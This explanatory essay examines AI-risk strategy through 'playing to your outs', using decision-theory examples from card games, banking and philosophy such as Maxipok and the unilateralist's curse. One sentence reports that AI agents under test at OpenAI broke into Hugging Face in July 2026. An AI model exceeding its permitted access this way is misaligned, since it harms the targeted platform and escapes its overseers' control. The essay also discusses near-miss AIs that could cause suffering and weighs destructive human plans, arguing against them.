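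Several people preferred Yudkowsky's wording for practical reasons. One argued that it is easier to judge whether an action is dignified than whether it makes extinction less likely. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, a person can't choose between them by comparing probabilities, but she can still see that one is a more serious attempt than another. The commenter compared this to a programmer tidying up code without knowing where the bugs are. Someone else thought that people who had already faced the likelihood of death would be calmer, and so more useful, if a chance of survival appeared at the last moment.

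Others found "playing to your outs" much more motivating, and one commenter wanted both that and Yudkowsky's framing. The commenter had gone through a period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017 and thought it had been important, but not the right mood for getting work done from hour to hour. On this view, people should read Yudkowsky first, so that they stop fooling themselves, and then think about outs when they sit down to work.

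Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, somewhat confident that his own phrase was good for people like him, and not very confident that it was better in general. He also said that a leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism had hurt their motivation. But that is one researcher's account, and the commenters chose to join the discussion, so none of this shows which phrase leads to better work.

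### Can people plan for an outcome without coming to expect it?

Yudkowsky fears that people who act as if a scheme will work will end up believing it. Ladish thinks a good player can act that way without coming to believe it. Psychologists have studied related questions, though with volunteers who had little at stake.

Some psychology experiments support Yudkowsky's argument. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People tended to think the victory they had imagined was more likely. Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that people become more confident in a claim after any task that requires them to treat it as true temporarily. Playing as though the card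 will come requires the same kind of temporary assumption.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a *deliberative* mindset, in which people are weighing whether to pursue a goal, from an *implemental* one, in which they have chosen a goal and are planning how to reach it. Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989), in *Effects of Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets on Illusion of Control*, put volunteers into one mindset or the other and then had them work out how much control a button gave them over a light. It gave them none, because the light came on equally often whether they pressed it or not. When the light came on often, people in the implemental mindset gave higher estimates of their control than people in the deliberative one.

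Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, ran three further experiments. They asked some students to plan a personal project they had already decided on, and others to weigh a decision they hadn't yet made. Afterwards, the planners thought more highly of themselves and felt less vulnerable to misfortune than the other students did. Their optimism had spread to matters unrelated to their plans. If the same thing happens to people working on AI risk, they would do well to estimate their chances before they start planning, or to ask someone who isn't involved in the plan.

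Work on desirability bias, the tendency to expect what one wants, is more encouraging for Ladish. In the standard experiment, people know how many cards in a deck are marked and win or lose money if a marked card comes up. They then predict whether the next card will be marked. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed these studies in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found that people predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. They found much less evidence of bias when people gave a probability instead.

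*The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (Windschitl et al., 2010) explains the difference by suggesting that people often know the odds but guess the outcome they want. A losing Magic player could likewise slam down her next card as though it were Lightning Helix while knowing that it probably isn't.

But those people knew what was in the deck. Nobody can count the worlds in which an alignment scheme works, so a hopeful guess can more easily turn into a belief. A planner can partly guard against this. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people were less biased towards an outcome they had explained if they also explained how things might turn out differently. A planner could likewise write down how her scheme might fail, and then how anyone might still survive if it did.

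### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky still expects AI to end the world by default, and journalists often ask him how he copes. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he says that he has "a great distaste for drama" and remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. He regards going mad in response as a cliché that a good author wouldn't write, and he doesn't want to be that character. He thinks an intelligent character wouldn't make bad decisions to express how upset he was. He doubts that his methods will help many other people, a more modest claim than the 2022 post made for dignity.

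He and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have also had to answer people who think that believers in doom should behave recklessly, for example by borrowing as much as they can because they don't expect to be alive to repay it. *What does it do to your daily life*, part of the book's online supplement, replies that no bank would agree to such a loan and that the two men won't lie to get one. It argues that living under the threat of annihilation "doesn't have to make you stupid" or make you stop fighting.

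By September 2026 the tone had become more combative. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They wanted everyone to help. Their tone is closer to that of Ladish's losing Magic player than to that of the patient he imagined when he heard "dying with dignity".

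Other writers have applied the reasoning to specific plans. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that without a slowdown, AI far smarter than people could arrive around early 2028. He argues that in many worlds where the leading company fails to solve alignment while its AI is rapidly improving itself, people can avoid catastrophe only by pausing or sharply slowing development within 6 to 12 months. He therefore wants most people without technical skills to drop slower projects and work toward a pause or slowdown, for example by pressing the AI companies or lobbying the state of California.

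A third option depends on an out in the strict sense. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jurkovic recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause if an incident about ten times as severe happens within six months. He also wants some people to keep working on AI alignment and control, in case such powerful AI does arrive soon. So he starts from what survival would require in a large group of worlds, and he doesn't want everyone to prepare for the same group.

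Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, accuses others of making the mistake that Jurkovic avoids. He describes two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, if nobody achieves a pause, the AI companies that take alignment seriously would use whatever lead they have over their rivals to do alignment research with very advanced AI, and release their own AI at the last moment. He thinks Plan A gives the better chance of survival but wants people to be ready for Plan C too.

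According to Alexander, newer members of the AI safety community often don't know that Plan C was a serious option, and older members treat it as discredited. Some of them would give up Plan C's chances of success to make a pause very slightly more likely. That is a mistake if Plan C could work, because they are ignoring worlds where they could still win without a pause. If Plan C couldn't work, every win needs a pause, and people are right to plan as though they will get one. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but he can't think of a better plan for a world without a pause.

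His Plan A also makes it harder to say what survival requires. People could use the pause to solve alignment, or they could try to make it last indefinitely. If an indefinite pause is possible, then survival doesn't even require solving alignment.

Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, questions that assumption more directly. She doesn't expect a meaningful pause, and she thinks there is a good chance that within three years AI will surpass top human experts and won't be aligned in the way its developers want. Many people tell her that humanity will have lost at that point. If so, she writes, most of what is worth hoping for lies in a small and shrinking share of possible futures. She disagrees that humanity will have lost, because she thinks people might be able to live and flourish alongside such AI. She also thinks that treating AI systems as enemies to be controlled has made that outcome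 less likely.

If Seru is right, people who assume that alignment will succeed are leaving out worlds where humanity could do well without it, and where the way they treat AI systems now might affect the outcome. If she is wrong, those worlds are lost and planning for them gains nothing. Yudkowsky's advice to stay ready for unexpected luck doesn't settle this, because he and Seru disagree about what would count as luck.

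## The case for counting how badly you lose

Yudkowsky, Ladish and their critics argued mostly about which worlds people can still win, and less about how much worse off a failed attempt might leave everyone. The size of a loss doesn't matter in the deciding game of a Magic match, but many payoffs are graded, meaning that some losses, or some wins, are better than others. A player who then plays to her outs without considering how badly she could lose can do worse than one who accepts a small defeat.

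### The break-even probability

Compare a safe plan with one that plays to an out, and let p be the probability that the out comes. If it comes, the player ends up better off by g than if she had played safe. If it doesn't, she ends up worse off by c. On average, playing to the out gains her pg and costs her (1 − p)c, so it is the better plan when

pg > (1 − p)c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(c + g) > c, and therefore

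p > c / (c + g)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, or how likely the out must be before playing to it is worth the extra loss when the out fails.

In a nearly hopeless game with a win-or-lose payoff, c is zero, so the break-even probability is also zero. This is why the odds of drawing End Hostilities dropped out of the earlier derivation. The odds matter when missing the out makes the result worse. If playing to an out gains nine times as much when it hits as it loses when it misses, the break-even probability is 10%, so a player should play to it at a 12% chance but not at 8%.

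The formula also explains the earlier variation in which normal play could win one in twenty of the games where End Hostilities didn't come. Preparing for the card raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points if the card came and lowered it by 5 if it didn't. The break-even probability was 5/45, or 11.1%, so preparing for a card with a 10% chance of coming was slightly worse than playing normally.

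Both g and c have to measure what the player wants, which may not be the points or chips in front of her.

### Pot odds

Poker players use this formula all the time and call it *pot odds*. The earlier player, who needs one more spade for a flush, has a 19.6% chance of drawing it. The pot holds 100 chips, including her opponent's latest bet, and she must add 20 to see the last card. Assume the flush would win and nobody bets again. Calling gains her 100 chips if the spade comes and costs her 20 if it doesn't, so she needs a chance of at least 20/120, or 16.7%, to break even. Her chance is higher than that, so she should call. She will lose about four times in five, but calling gains her about 3.5 chips on average.

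If she has to add 50 chips to win the same 100, she needs a 50/150, or 33.3%, chance of winning to break even. Calling loses about 21 chips on average, although her outs haven't changed. With a 19.6% chance of winning the 100 chips, she should add at most about 24. Some of the 100 may have been hers earlier in the hand, but that makes no difference, since she gets them back only if she wins the pot.

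Later betting can change the answer. An opponent who doesn't notice the flush may call another bet, but to justify the 50-chip call she would have to win an average of about 106 more chips each time her spade came. False outs make calling less worthwhile. Against the three eights in the earlier example she had seven outs instead of nine, a chance of about 16%, so even the 20-chip call would have been a small mistake.

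### A bridge contract that will probably fail

A bridge declarer can often choose how badly to fail. Say her contract is four spades, so she needs ten tricks. Her side is *vulnerable*, a status the rules assign before the deal that raises both bonuses and penalties. She scores 620 points if she makes the contract and loses 100 for each trick she falls short.

She can take nine tricks for certain, which scores −100. Or she can play for one opponent to hold a particular card. If he has it, she takes ten tricks and scores 620. If he doesn't, she takes only seven and scores −300. Compared with taking the nine tricks, playing to this out gains 720 points when it works and loses 200 when it fails, so the break-even probability is 200/920, or 21.7%.

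If the chance is 20%, playing for the contract averages 0.2 × 620 − 0.8 × 300 = −116 points, which is 16 points worse than accepting down one. The usual advice to assume a favourable layout is wrong here.

If she held the same cards when her side was not vulnerable, the contract would be worth 420 points and each undertrick would lose 50, so she would be risking 100 to gain 470. The break-even probability would fall to 17.5%, so the same 20% chance would be worth taking.

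Most serious bridge players play *duplicate* rather than playing for total points. In duplicate, several tables play the same deals, and each pair compares its score with those of the pairs who held the same cards. In the form called *matchpoints*, a pair gets one point for every such pair it beats and half a point for every tie, so outscoring a pair by 10 counts as much as outscoring it by 1,000.

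If all the other declarers settle for −100, our declarer can tie with them and get 50% of the matchpoints. Playing to the out gives her 100% if it works and nothing if it doesn't. She could gain or lose the same amount, so she needs an even chance of success.

She also needs an even chance that the out works if all the other declarers play to it. The missing card is in the same place at every table, so copying them guarantees a tie. Playing safe would beat them all whenever the out fails.

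The calculation changes if most of the others have an easier time, perhaps because their opponents began with a more helpful card. Suppose four-fifths of them make the contract and the rest score −100. Going down one is then worth 10% of the matchpoints, making the contract is worth 60%, and going down three is worth nothing. She risks 10 percentage points to gain 50, so a 20% chance of making the contract is enough.

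In a team match, her teammates hold the opponents' cards at a second table. The scorers convert the difference between the two results into International Match Points (IMPs), on a scale that shrinks big differences more than small ones. A difference of 200 points is worth 5 IMPs, while 720 points is worth only 12. She risks 5 IMPs to gain 12 if the declarer at the other table scores −100. If he makes the contract, she loses 12 IMPs by playing safe and 14 by going down three, so trying to make the contract risks only 2 more.

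| Scoring | Cost if the out fails | Gain if it comes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total points, vulnerable | 200 | 720 | 21.7% |
| Total points, not vulnerable | 100 | 470 | 17.5% |
| Matchpoints, all the others score −100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Matchpoints, most of the others make it | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Team match, other table scores −100 | 5 IMPs | 12 IMPs | 29.4% |
| Team match, other table makes it | 2 IMPs | 12 IMPs | 14.3% |

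Her cards are the same in every row, yet a 20% out is worth playing to in only three of the six.

### Prizes for coming third

Poker tournaments pay players according to where they finish, so a chip can be worth more to one player than to another. In a lecture for a poker course at MIT, Ma explains how to value chips with the independent chip model. The model assumes that a player's chance of coming first equals her share of all the chips. To find her chance of coming second, you suppose in turn that each of the other players comes first, and take her share of the remaining chips.

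In his example, three players remain with 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 chips, and the prizes are $5, $3 and $2. The player with the fewest chips has a 20% chance of coming first. If the leader wins, which happens half the time, she has 2,000 of the other 5,000 chips and so a 40% chance of second place. If the middle player wins, which happens 30% of the time, she has 2,000 of the other 7,000. Her overall chance of coming second is about 29%. She is sure of at least $2, and her chances of the larger prizes make her position worth $2.89. That is more than a fifth of the $10 in prizes, although she has only a fifth of the chips.

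Suppose the leader now bets enough that calling would put all her chips at risk. If she calls and loses, she leaves with $2, which costs her $0.89. If she calls and wins, she has 4,000 chips and the others have 3,000 each. Under the same model, her chips are then worth $3.54, a gain of $0.66. She therefore needs about a 57% chance of winning to break even. In a cash game, where chips are money, she would need only 50% (ignoring the small forced bets).

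Ma says this effect is greatest at the final table and just before players start to win prizes, and that players can ignore it early in a tournament. It also affects calling more than betting. A player who bets everything first may win because everyone else folds, and the others fold more often because a call could knock them out. So at a final table Ma bets all his chips with some fairly weak hands, but folds better ones when someone else has already bet everything.

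A winner-take-all tournament has no such effect. Only first place wins a prize, so the player goes back to maximizing her chips.

But an all-or-nothing prize can also call for extreme caution, as in a *satellite*, a tournament where the prizes are places in a bigger one. If ten of a hundred players will qualify, the tenth gets the same prize as the first. Ma says that a player can sometimes make a case for folding two aces, the best starting hand. Suppose she will qualify 95% of the time if she folds, but will be eliminated if she calls and loses. Even if winning the hand would guarantee her a place, she would need to win it at least 95% of the time for calling to be as good as folding, and two aces win only about 85% of the time against a random hand.

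### Gambling for resurrection

Sometimes the person who chooses a plan doesn't bear all the losses if it fails. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has only $95 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the depositors lose $5 million. It could instead gamble, with a 10% chance of turning the $95 million into $120 million and a 90% chance of turning it into $70 million.

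For the owners and depositors together, the gamble risks $25 million to gain $25 million, so it needs at least an even chance of success to be worth taking. If it works, the owners keep the $20 million left after paying the depositors. If it fails, they get nothing, just as they would have without the gamble. Their c is zero, so any chance of success is enough for them. On average, the gamble gives them $2 million and costs the depositors $22 million. The owners are playing to their outs correctly, but only because the depositors bear the extra loss if the gamble fails. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*.

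Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2012), in *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis*, looked for this behaviour in the records of New Century, the second-largest American lender of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. From 2003 the company kept about a fifth of its new loans instead of selling them. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2004, those loans endangered the company. That year, interest-only loans rose from 2% to 20% of its new lending.

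Someone with an interest-only loan repays no principal for the first two years. Then the payments jump, and many borrowers can manage only by taking out a new loan, which they can get only if the house has risen in value. New Century was therefore making loans that did well if house prices kept rising and badly if they didn't. But if prices collapsed, the loans it had already kept would bankrupt it anyway, so its shareholders had little reason to care how much more it lost in that case.

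The company also made more of these loans in places where house prices tended to move with the value of its old loans. It raised the share of profits it paid to shareholders from around 5% to 90% or more, and creditors can't easily recover money once shareholders have it. It went bankrupt in 2007.

In an earlier version of the study, *Going for broke* (2010), Landier and his co-authors model shareholders who condition on survival, valuing a new loan only by what it pays if the company survives. This can change a company's choices even when bankruptcy is unlikely. With an assumed 3% chance of bankruptcy, shareholders could still gain from a project worth less than it cost, as long as it did well when the old loans did.

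In *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst*, William Black (2015) disputes this account of New Century. He calls the company a classic "accounting control fraud" and says that investigations of failed savings banks had discredited the gambling explanation by 1984. If he is right, the people in charge were making money from the false accounts whether or not the company survived, so they weren't playing to an out. Fraud could explain bad loans and large payouts, but it is less clear why it would lead a company to favour places where prices moved with its old loans.

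New Century may instead just have been following the market, since other lenders took up similar loans at about the same time. Landier and colleagues found that lenders who had kept more of their own loans in 2003 went on to make more loans with delayed repayment in 2005. That fits their explanation, but they compared only a few companies.

Most banks in trouble don't seem to gamble. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) studied thousands of American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth on two measures: the share of its funding that came from its owners, and the size of the loss it could absorb relative to the usual swings in its earnings. Such a bank was far more likely than others to fail within three years.

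Distressed banks on average became safer over the next year. They cut dividends, made fewer loans and raised money from their owners, whose share of the funding rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the first period and 0.55 in the second. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that managers worry about their reputations, depositors rushing to withdraw their money and regulators stepping in. So the owners' c is often well above zero. The study covers commercial banks, so its findings may not apply to a mortgage lender like New Century, which had no depositors.

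Political leaders can be in a similar position during a war. The political scientist Hein Goemans argues that democracies and dictatorships tend to get out of wars they are losing, while governments in between are more likely to keep fighting in the hope of still winning. Leaders of these mixed regimes expect severe punishment at home even for a moderate defeat, so a crushing defeat would be little worse for them, though it would be worse for their soldiers.

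### What a small chance of survival is worth

A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought that Ladish's phrase would lead people to ignore the harm their plans cause. The commenter wrote that the advice suits games where "the worst win is better than the best not-win", but that life may not be like that. A drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chance of surviving AI by 2%, but might not be if it improved that chance by only 0.02%. A person who thinks only about winning would take the action in both cases if it was her best out.

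In this example people make the sacrifice whether or not the plan works. If survival is worth V and they give up something worth k, then c is k and g is V − k, so the break-even probability is k/V. A 2% gain justifies giving up at most a fiftieth of the value of survival, and a 0.02% gain justifies at most a five-thousandth.

Ladish wrote in his post that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. The commenter replied that this answers the wrong question, because when every plan has a very low chance, what matters is whether the plans with the *best* chance are crazy or violent.

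A better reply is that a five-thousandth of the value of survival is still enormous. More than eight billion people are alive, and a five-thousandth of eight billion is 1.6 million. Almost anything one person could give up, such as a career or savings, is small in comparison.

Whether a larger sacrifice is worth making depends on how much it improves the chance of survival. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cause ten million deaths by delaying new medicines. Counting only people alive today, the pause is well worth it if it raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which saves 160 million lives on average, but not if it raises the chance by 0.02 points, which saves 1.6 million.

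Some sacrifices are losses even in the worlds where everyone dies, though someone who expects to lose might also say that most are not. If she spends her pension on alignment research and AI kills everyone before she retires, she hasn't missed the money. But if she spends a year away from her children, she loses as much in those worlds as in any other, and perhaps more if it was one of their last.

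### Bostrom's rule

The pause looks much better if future generations also count, since they could vastly outnumber the people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a simple rule from this idea, called *Maxipok*. People who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or something that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian world government that never ends.

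Maxipok treats the whole future as a win-or-lose payoff, with every OK outcome counting as a win. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. He also said the idea of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many fall in between.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks there are many outcomes between winning and losing. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), his essay for the research organization Forethought, separates *Surviving* from *Flourishing*, which is how good the future is if humanity survives. He thinks even a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. He puts work on Flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on Surviving, because more is at stake and fewer people work on it, though progress is probably harder.

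Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example where Maxipok does harm. In it, small terrorist groups can kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and every future generation would be 5% worse off. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

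Bostrom's rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons for believing this. One is that any civilization good enough to survive might keep learning and end up close to the best, though a dictator who lived forever might learn what is good and not care.

Or perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilizations would come close to it. *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even then, there is probably no limit to how *bad* a future can be.

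The third reason is that the best use of the universe's resources might be so much better than any other that a future without it would be almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups will probably control different parts of the universe. If half of it goes to people who use it in the best way and the rest is wasted, the future is still about half as good as it could be.

Several readers on the forum defended Maxipok. One argued that a weaker split between good and bad futures would be enough for most purposes. This reader thought most of the bad choices a civilization could make permanent would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it might have had. Those would already count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok tells people to prevent. The same reader wanted proof that something better than Maxipok exists, and practical advice for finding it.

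Another person thought that Maxipok makes agreement easier. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

People who already expect a catastrophe have a stronger reply, which comes from Forethought's own mathematics. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. Let b stand for doing nothing and x for some action. The action then changes the expected value of the future by

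(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part comes from making survival more likely and the second from making the surviving futures better or worse. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5, so the total is −4. If the risk of extinction without a world government were 50% instead of 1%, the first part would be 50 and the total would be 45. The world government is worth having whenever it removes an extinction risk of more than 5%.

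Improving the futures in which humanity survives adds less expected value when survival is less likely. For someone who puts the chance of survival at 2%, making every surviving future a tenth better adds only a fifth as much expected value as raising that chance to 3%. MacAskill's argument is therefore much stronger for people who think humanity will probably survive than for people like Yudkowsky. But a person who greatly overestimates the danger will accept the world government when she should have refused it, and future generations may not be able to undo her mistake.

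### Outcomes worse than extinction

Maxipok also treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. Some people think a future full of suffering would be much worse than no future at all, and that an AI which almost shared human values might be more likely to produce one. An AI with completely alien goals would probably have no use for people, so it might kill them and leave nothing behind that could suffer. An AI with nearly the right goals would want people in its future, but if its designers had left something out, it might, for instance, keep everyone alive indefinitely without caring whether they were in pain. A plan that brings humanity closer to success could therefore also make this kind of near miss more likely.

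Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0. A plan raises the chance of a good future from 1% to 3%, but also raises the chance of a near miss from 0.1% to 1%. If a near miss is worth -100, the plan adds 2 to the expected value and subtracts 0.9, so it is worth trying. It is not worth trying if a near miss is worth -1,000, because the plan then subtracts 9. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real ones.

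One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that there will ever be vast numbers of lives worse than death. If a life is worse than death when the person living it would rather die, few such lives would last long in a future where people could end them. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten people who care about it. A near miss could be another exception if it produced an AI that kept people alive even when they wanted to die. The argument also applies poorly to animals, which may suffer without being able to choose death.

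People also disagree about whether survival is good on average. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter zdgroff judged the future's value if civilization survives to be positive, "but not robustly". If that value were negative, g would be negative too, and no chance of survival would be high enough to justify the attempt.

The best answer to the near-miss argument is that people can try to make failure less terrible while they work on success. Suppose the researchers in the example change their design so that the AI shuts down when something goes wrong. This lowers the chance of a good future from 3% to 2.5% but brings the chance of a near miss back down to 0.1%. Compared with doing nothing, the plan now adds 1.5 to the expected value, however bad a near miss would be. Someone who strictly followed Bostrom's rule would refuse the change,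 because it makes an OK outcome less likely.

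## Whether the worlds written off are really lost

Even when every loss is equally bad, playing to an out can lower a player's chance of winning. The rule lets her ignore worlds where she loses whatever she does. If she is wrong about those worlds and her plan throws away a chance she had in them, she may give up more there than she gains in the worlds where the out comes.

Suppose a research group must choose between an ambitious scheme and steady work on AI safety. The scheme can succeed only if AI systems have a convenient property, and there is a 5% chance that they do. All the numbers in this example are invented.

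| Plan | Wins if the property exists (5%) | Wins if it doesn't (95%) | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | 80% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Steady work | 20% | 4% | 4.8% |

If the group treats the 95% as lost, it compares the scheme's 80% chance with steady work's 20% and chooses the scheme, which is the worse plan. Steady work has only a 4% chance in the worlds written off, but those worlds are so likely that they supply 3.8 of its 4.8 percentage points.

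The scheme is 60 points better if the property exists, which adds 3 points overall because the property is 5% likely. Steady work more than makes up those 3 points if its chance of success without the property is above about 3.2%. At 3%, the group should choose the scheme. The break-even formula leads to the same comparison. The scheme gains 60 points if the property exists and loses 4 if it doesn't, so the property would have to be at least 4/64, or 6.25%, likely for the scheme to be worth choosing.

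Nobody can tell a 4% chance of surviving advanced AI from a 3% chance. A Magic player can often check that she will lose by adding up the damage her opponent's creatures will do next turn, but the group has only rounded a small chance down to zero, and here that rounding changes the answer.

The table also leaves out anyone outside the group who is working on the problem. If a thousand equally useful people together supply that 4%, each supplies 0.004 of a percentage point, so one of them can leave to try a long shot and barely reduce the total, unless the long shot damages the others' work. For example, if someone invents a scare about AI and journalists expose it, the public may stop trusting all thousand.

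### When the plan changes the odds

The research group was wrong about its chances within a world. A planner can correctly estimate her chances within every world and still choose badly if her plan changes which world she ends up in.

The philosopher James Joyce gives a standard example. You park in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" your car for $10. You know that people who refuse come back to a smashed windshield, which costs $400 to replace, and that people who pay don't. You could reason that the windshield will be either smashed or whole when you return, and that either way you would rather have kept the $10, but if you refuse for that reason, you will have to pay $400 for a new windshield.

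This is dominance reasoning, like the argument for preparing for End Hostilities. It fails here because refusing to pay makes a smashed windshield more likely, so the probability of each world depends on which plan you choose. The businessman whose purchase helped elect the mayor he feared had the same problem.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a company that cares about safety is deciding whether to start building the most advanced systems. It would add 1 percentage point to humanity's chance of survival whether dangerous AI comes early or late, but its entry would also speed up the race.

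| Choice | Survival if AI comes early | Survival if AI comes late | Chance that it comes early | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2% | 10% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Enter | 3% | 11% | 70% | 5.4% |

Whether someone assumes that AI is coming early or late, they will want the company in the race. Yet entering lowers the overall chance of winning, because it could make AI come early.

The remedy is to describe worlds by facts the plan can't change. In Joyce's example, the relevant fact is that the man smashes the windshields of people who don't pay. Given that, paying costs $10 and refusing costs $400, so the puzzle disappears. For the company, there is a 20% chance that AI will come early if it enters and not otherwise. In that case, entering cuts humanity's chance from 10% to 3%. In the other 80% of cases, entering raises it by 1 point, so on average entering lowers humanity's chance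 by 0.6 of a point. The company had counted that 20% under "AI comes early" and treated it as bad luck to plan around, although its own choice would determine whether AI came early.

### Outs that nobody can list

A Magic player can go through her deck and list her outs. People facing AI risk can't, which is why Joe_Collman objected to Ladish's phrase. Joe_Collman warned that what they take for an out may not be one, and that the outs they can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs she knows will feel that she is playing to her outs, even while she ruins others she never noticed.

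How much this matters depends on how much of humanity's chance of survival lies outside the outs a planner knows about. Suppose the known outs hold a tenth of that chance, and her plan triples the chance of winning through them but lowers the chance of surviving any other way. The plan adds two-tenths of the original total, so it stops being worthwhile if it destroys more than about 22% of the other nine-tenths. If the known outs held half of the total, the same plan would be worthwhile even if it destroyed the other half.

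One unlisted out may be that the position is less bad than it looks. The commenter with experience of card games, who raised this possibility, concluded that people shouldn't play to their outs until they are extremely sure they know all of them, which in practice means hardly ever.

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard. But he didn't think Yudkowsky's wording made it any easier, and he expected that in most worlds where people win, somebody will have found some outs and played to them. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he admitted that he knew of none himself. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping someone would find a good one. That is close to what the table above calls steady work, since the same preparation could serve many outs. The objection is therefore stronger against the phrase "play to your outs" than against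 what Ladish was doing.

The discussion then turned to how people come to believe that they have only one out. A commenter said that delaying AI to gain time looks like an out, and that many harmful ways of delaying it would be rational if there were no other way to survive. People can come to believe there is no other way just by forgetting to ask whether anyone will think of something better.

The same commenter thought it much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. If one destructive plan undoes the work of a hundred good ones, a slogan does net good only if it inspires more than a hundred good plans for each destructive one. The commenter expected Ladish's post to push a large majority of readers in a good direction, but thought a few going the other way would be enough to cause trouble.

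Ladish called this a legitimate concern. He replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, because wrecking other people's work takes less skill than achieving something of one's own. The attack fell far short of the cult's aims, but it still killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

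He also thought too few people were trying to make good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He agreed with Yudkowsky's warnings against unethical acts but was frustrated that readers expected him to repeat them. He compared this to advising people to stand up to bullies and having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone.

### Many players with different outs

A Magic player plays her hand alone, but one critic of Ladish's phrase imagined a hundred people following it at cross-purposes. Another commenter explained that a plan that depends on a false assumption is likely to hurt whatever chances remain, and that the harm is worse when different people commit to different plans.

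Suppose steady work gives humanity a 4% chance. Each new scheme has a 0.5% chance of success on its own, but it cuts every other effort's chance by a tenth. With one scheme, the total rises to 4.1%. With ten, it falls to 3.3%, below the original 4%. Each of the ten planners could correctly show that her scheme alone would raise the total. But she also needs to know how many others are trying, because each scheme after the second lowers the total.

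Those planners judged their own schemes correctly. When people make mistakes, a further problem arises, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, several people want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can launch a given project. Each estimates its value, with some random error, and launches it if the estimate is positive. So the project goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile, whatever the rest think.

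If each person has a probability q of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and there are n people whose errors are independent, the chance that someone launches it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Say the project is worth −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then q, the chance that one person acting alone launches the project, is about 16%. With five people who are each no more reckless or less competent than that person, somebody launches it 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97% of the time.

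People who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding a stronger case before they act. If each of the five acts only when her estimate is above 0.8, the chance of the harmful project falls from 58% to 17%. A good project worth +1 still goes ahead 99% of the time, because only one of the five has to be convinced. If they vote instead, the harmful project goes ahead 3% of the time and the good one 97%.

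Playing to an out can push people the other way, because someone who thinks everyone will die without her project sees little harm in trying it and acts on a weaker case than she would normally accept. A vote won't help much if the whole group has overestimated the danger for the same reason, since the model depends on errors being independent.

### Campaigning for a pause at the expense of the fallback

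In *Against SURA* (October 2026), Alexander accuses some campaigners for a global pause of wrecking Plan C, his fallback if there is no such pause. He coined the acronym SURA for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

According to Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA think a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. They want its worried employees to quit, including those who work on alignment. They also think a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries won't.

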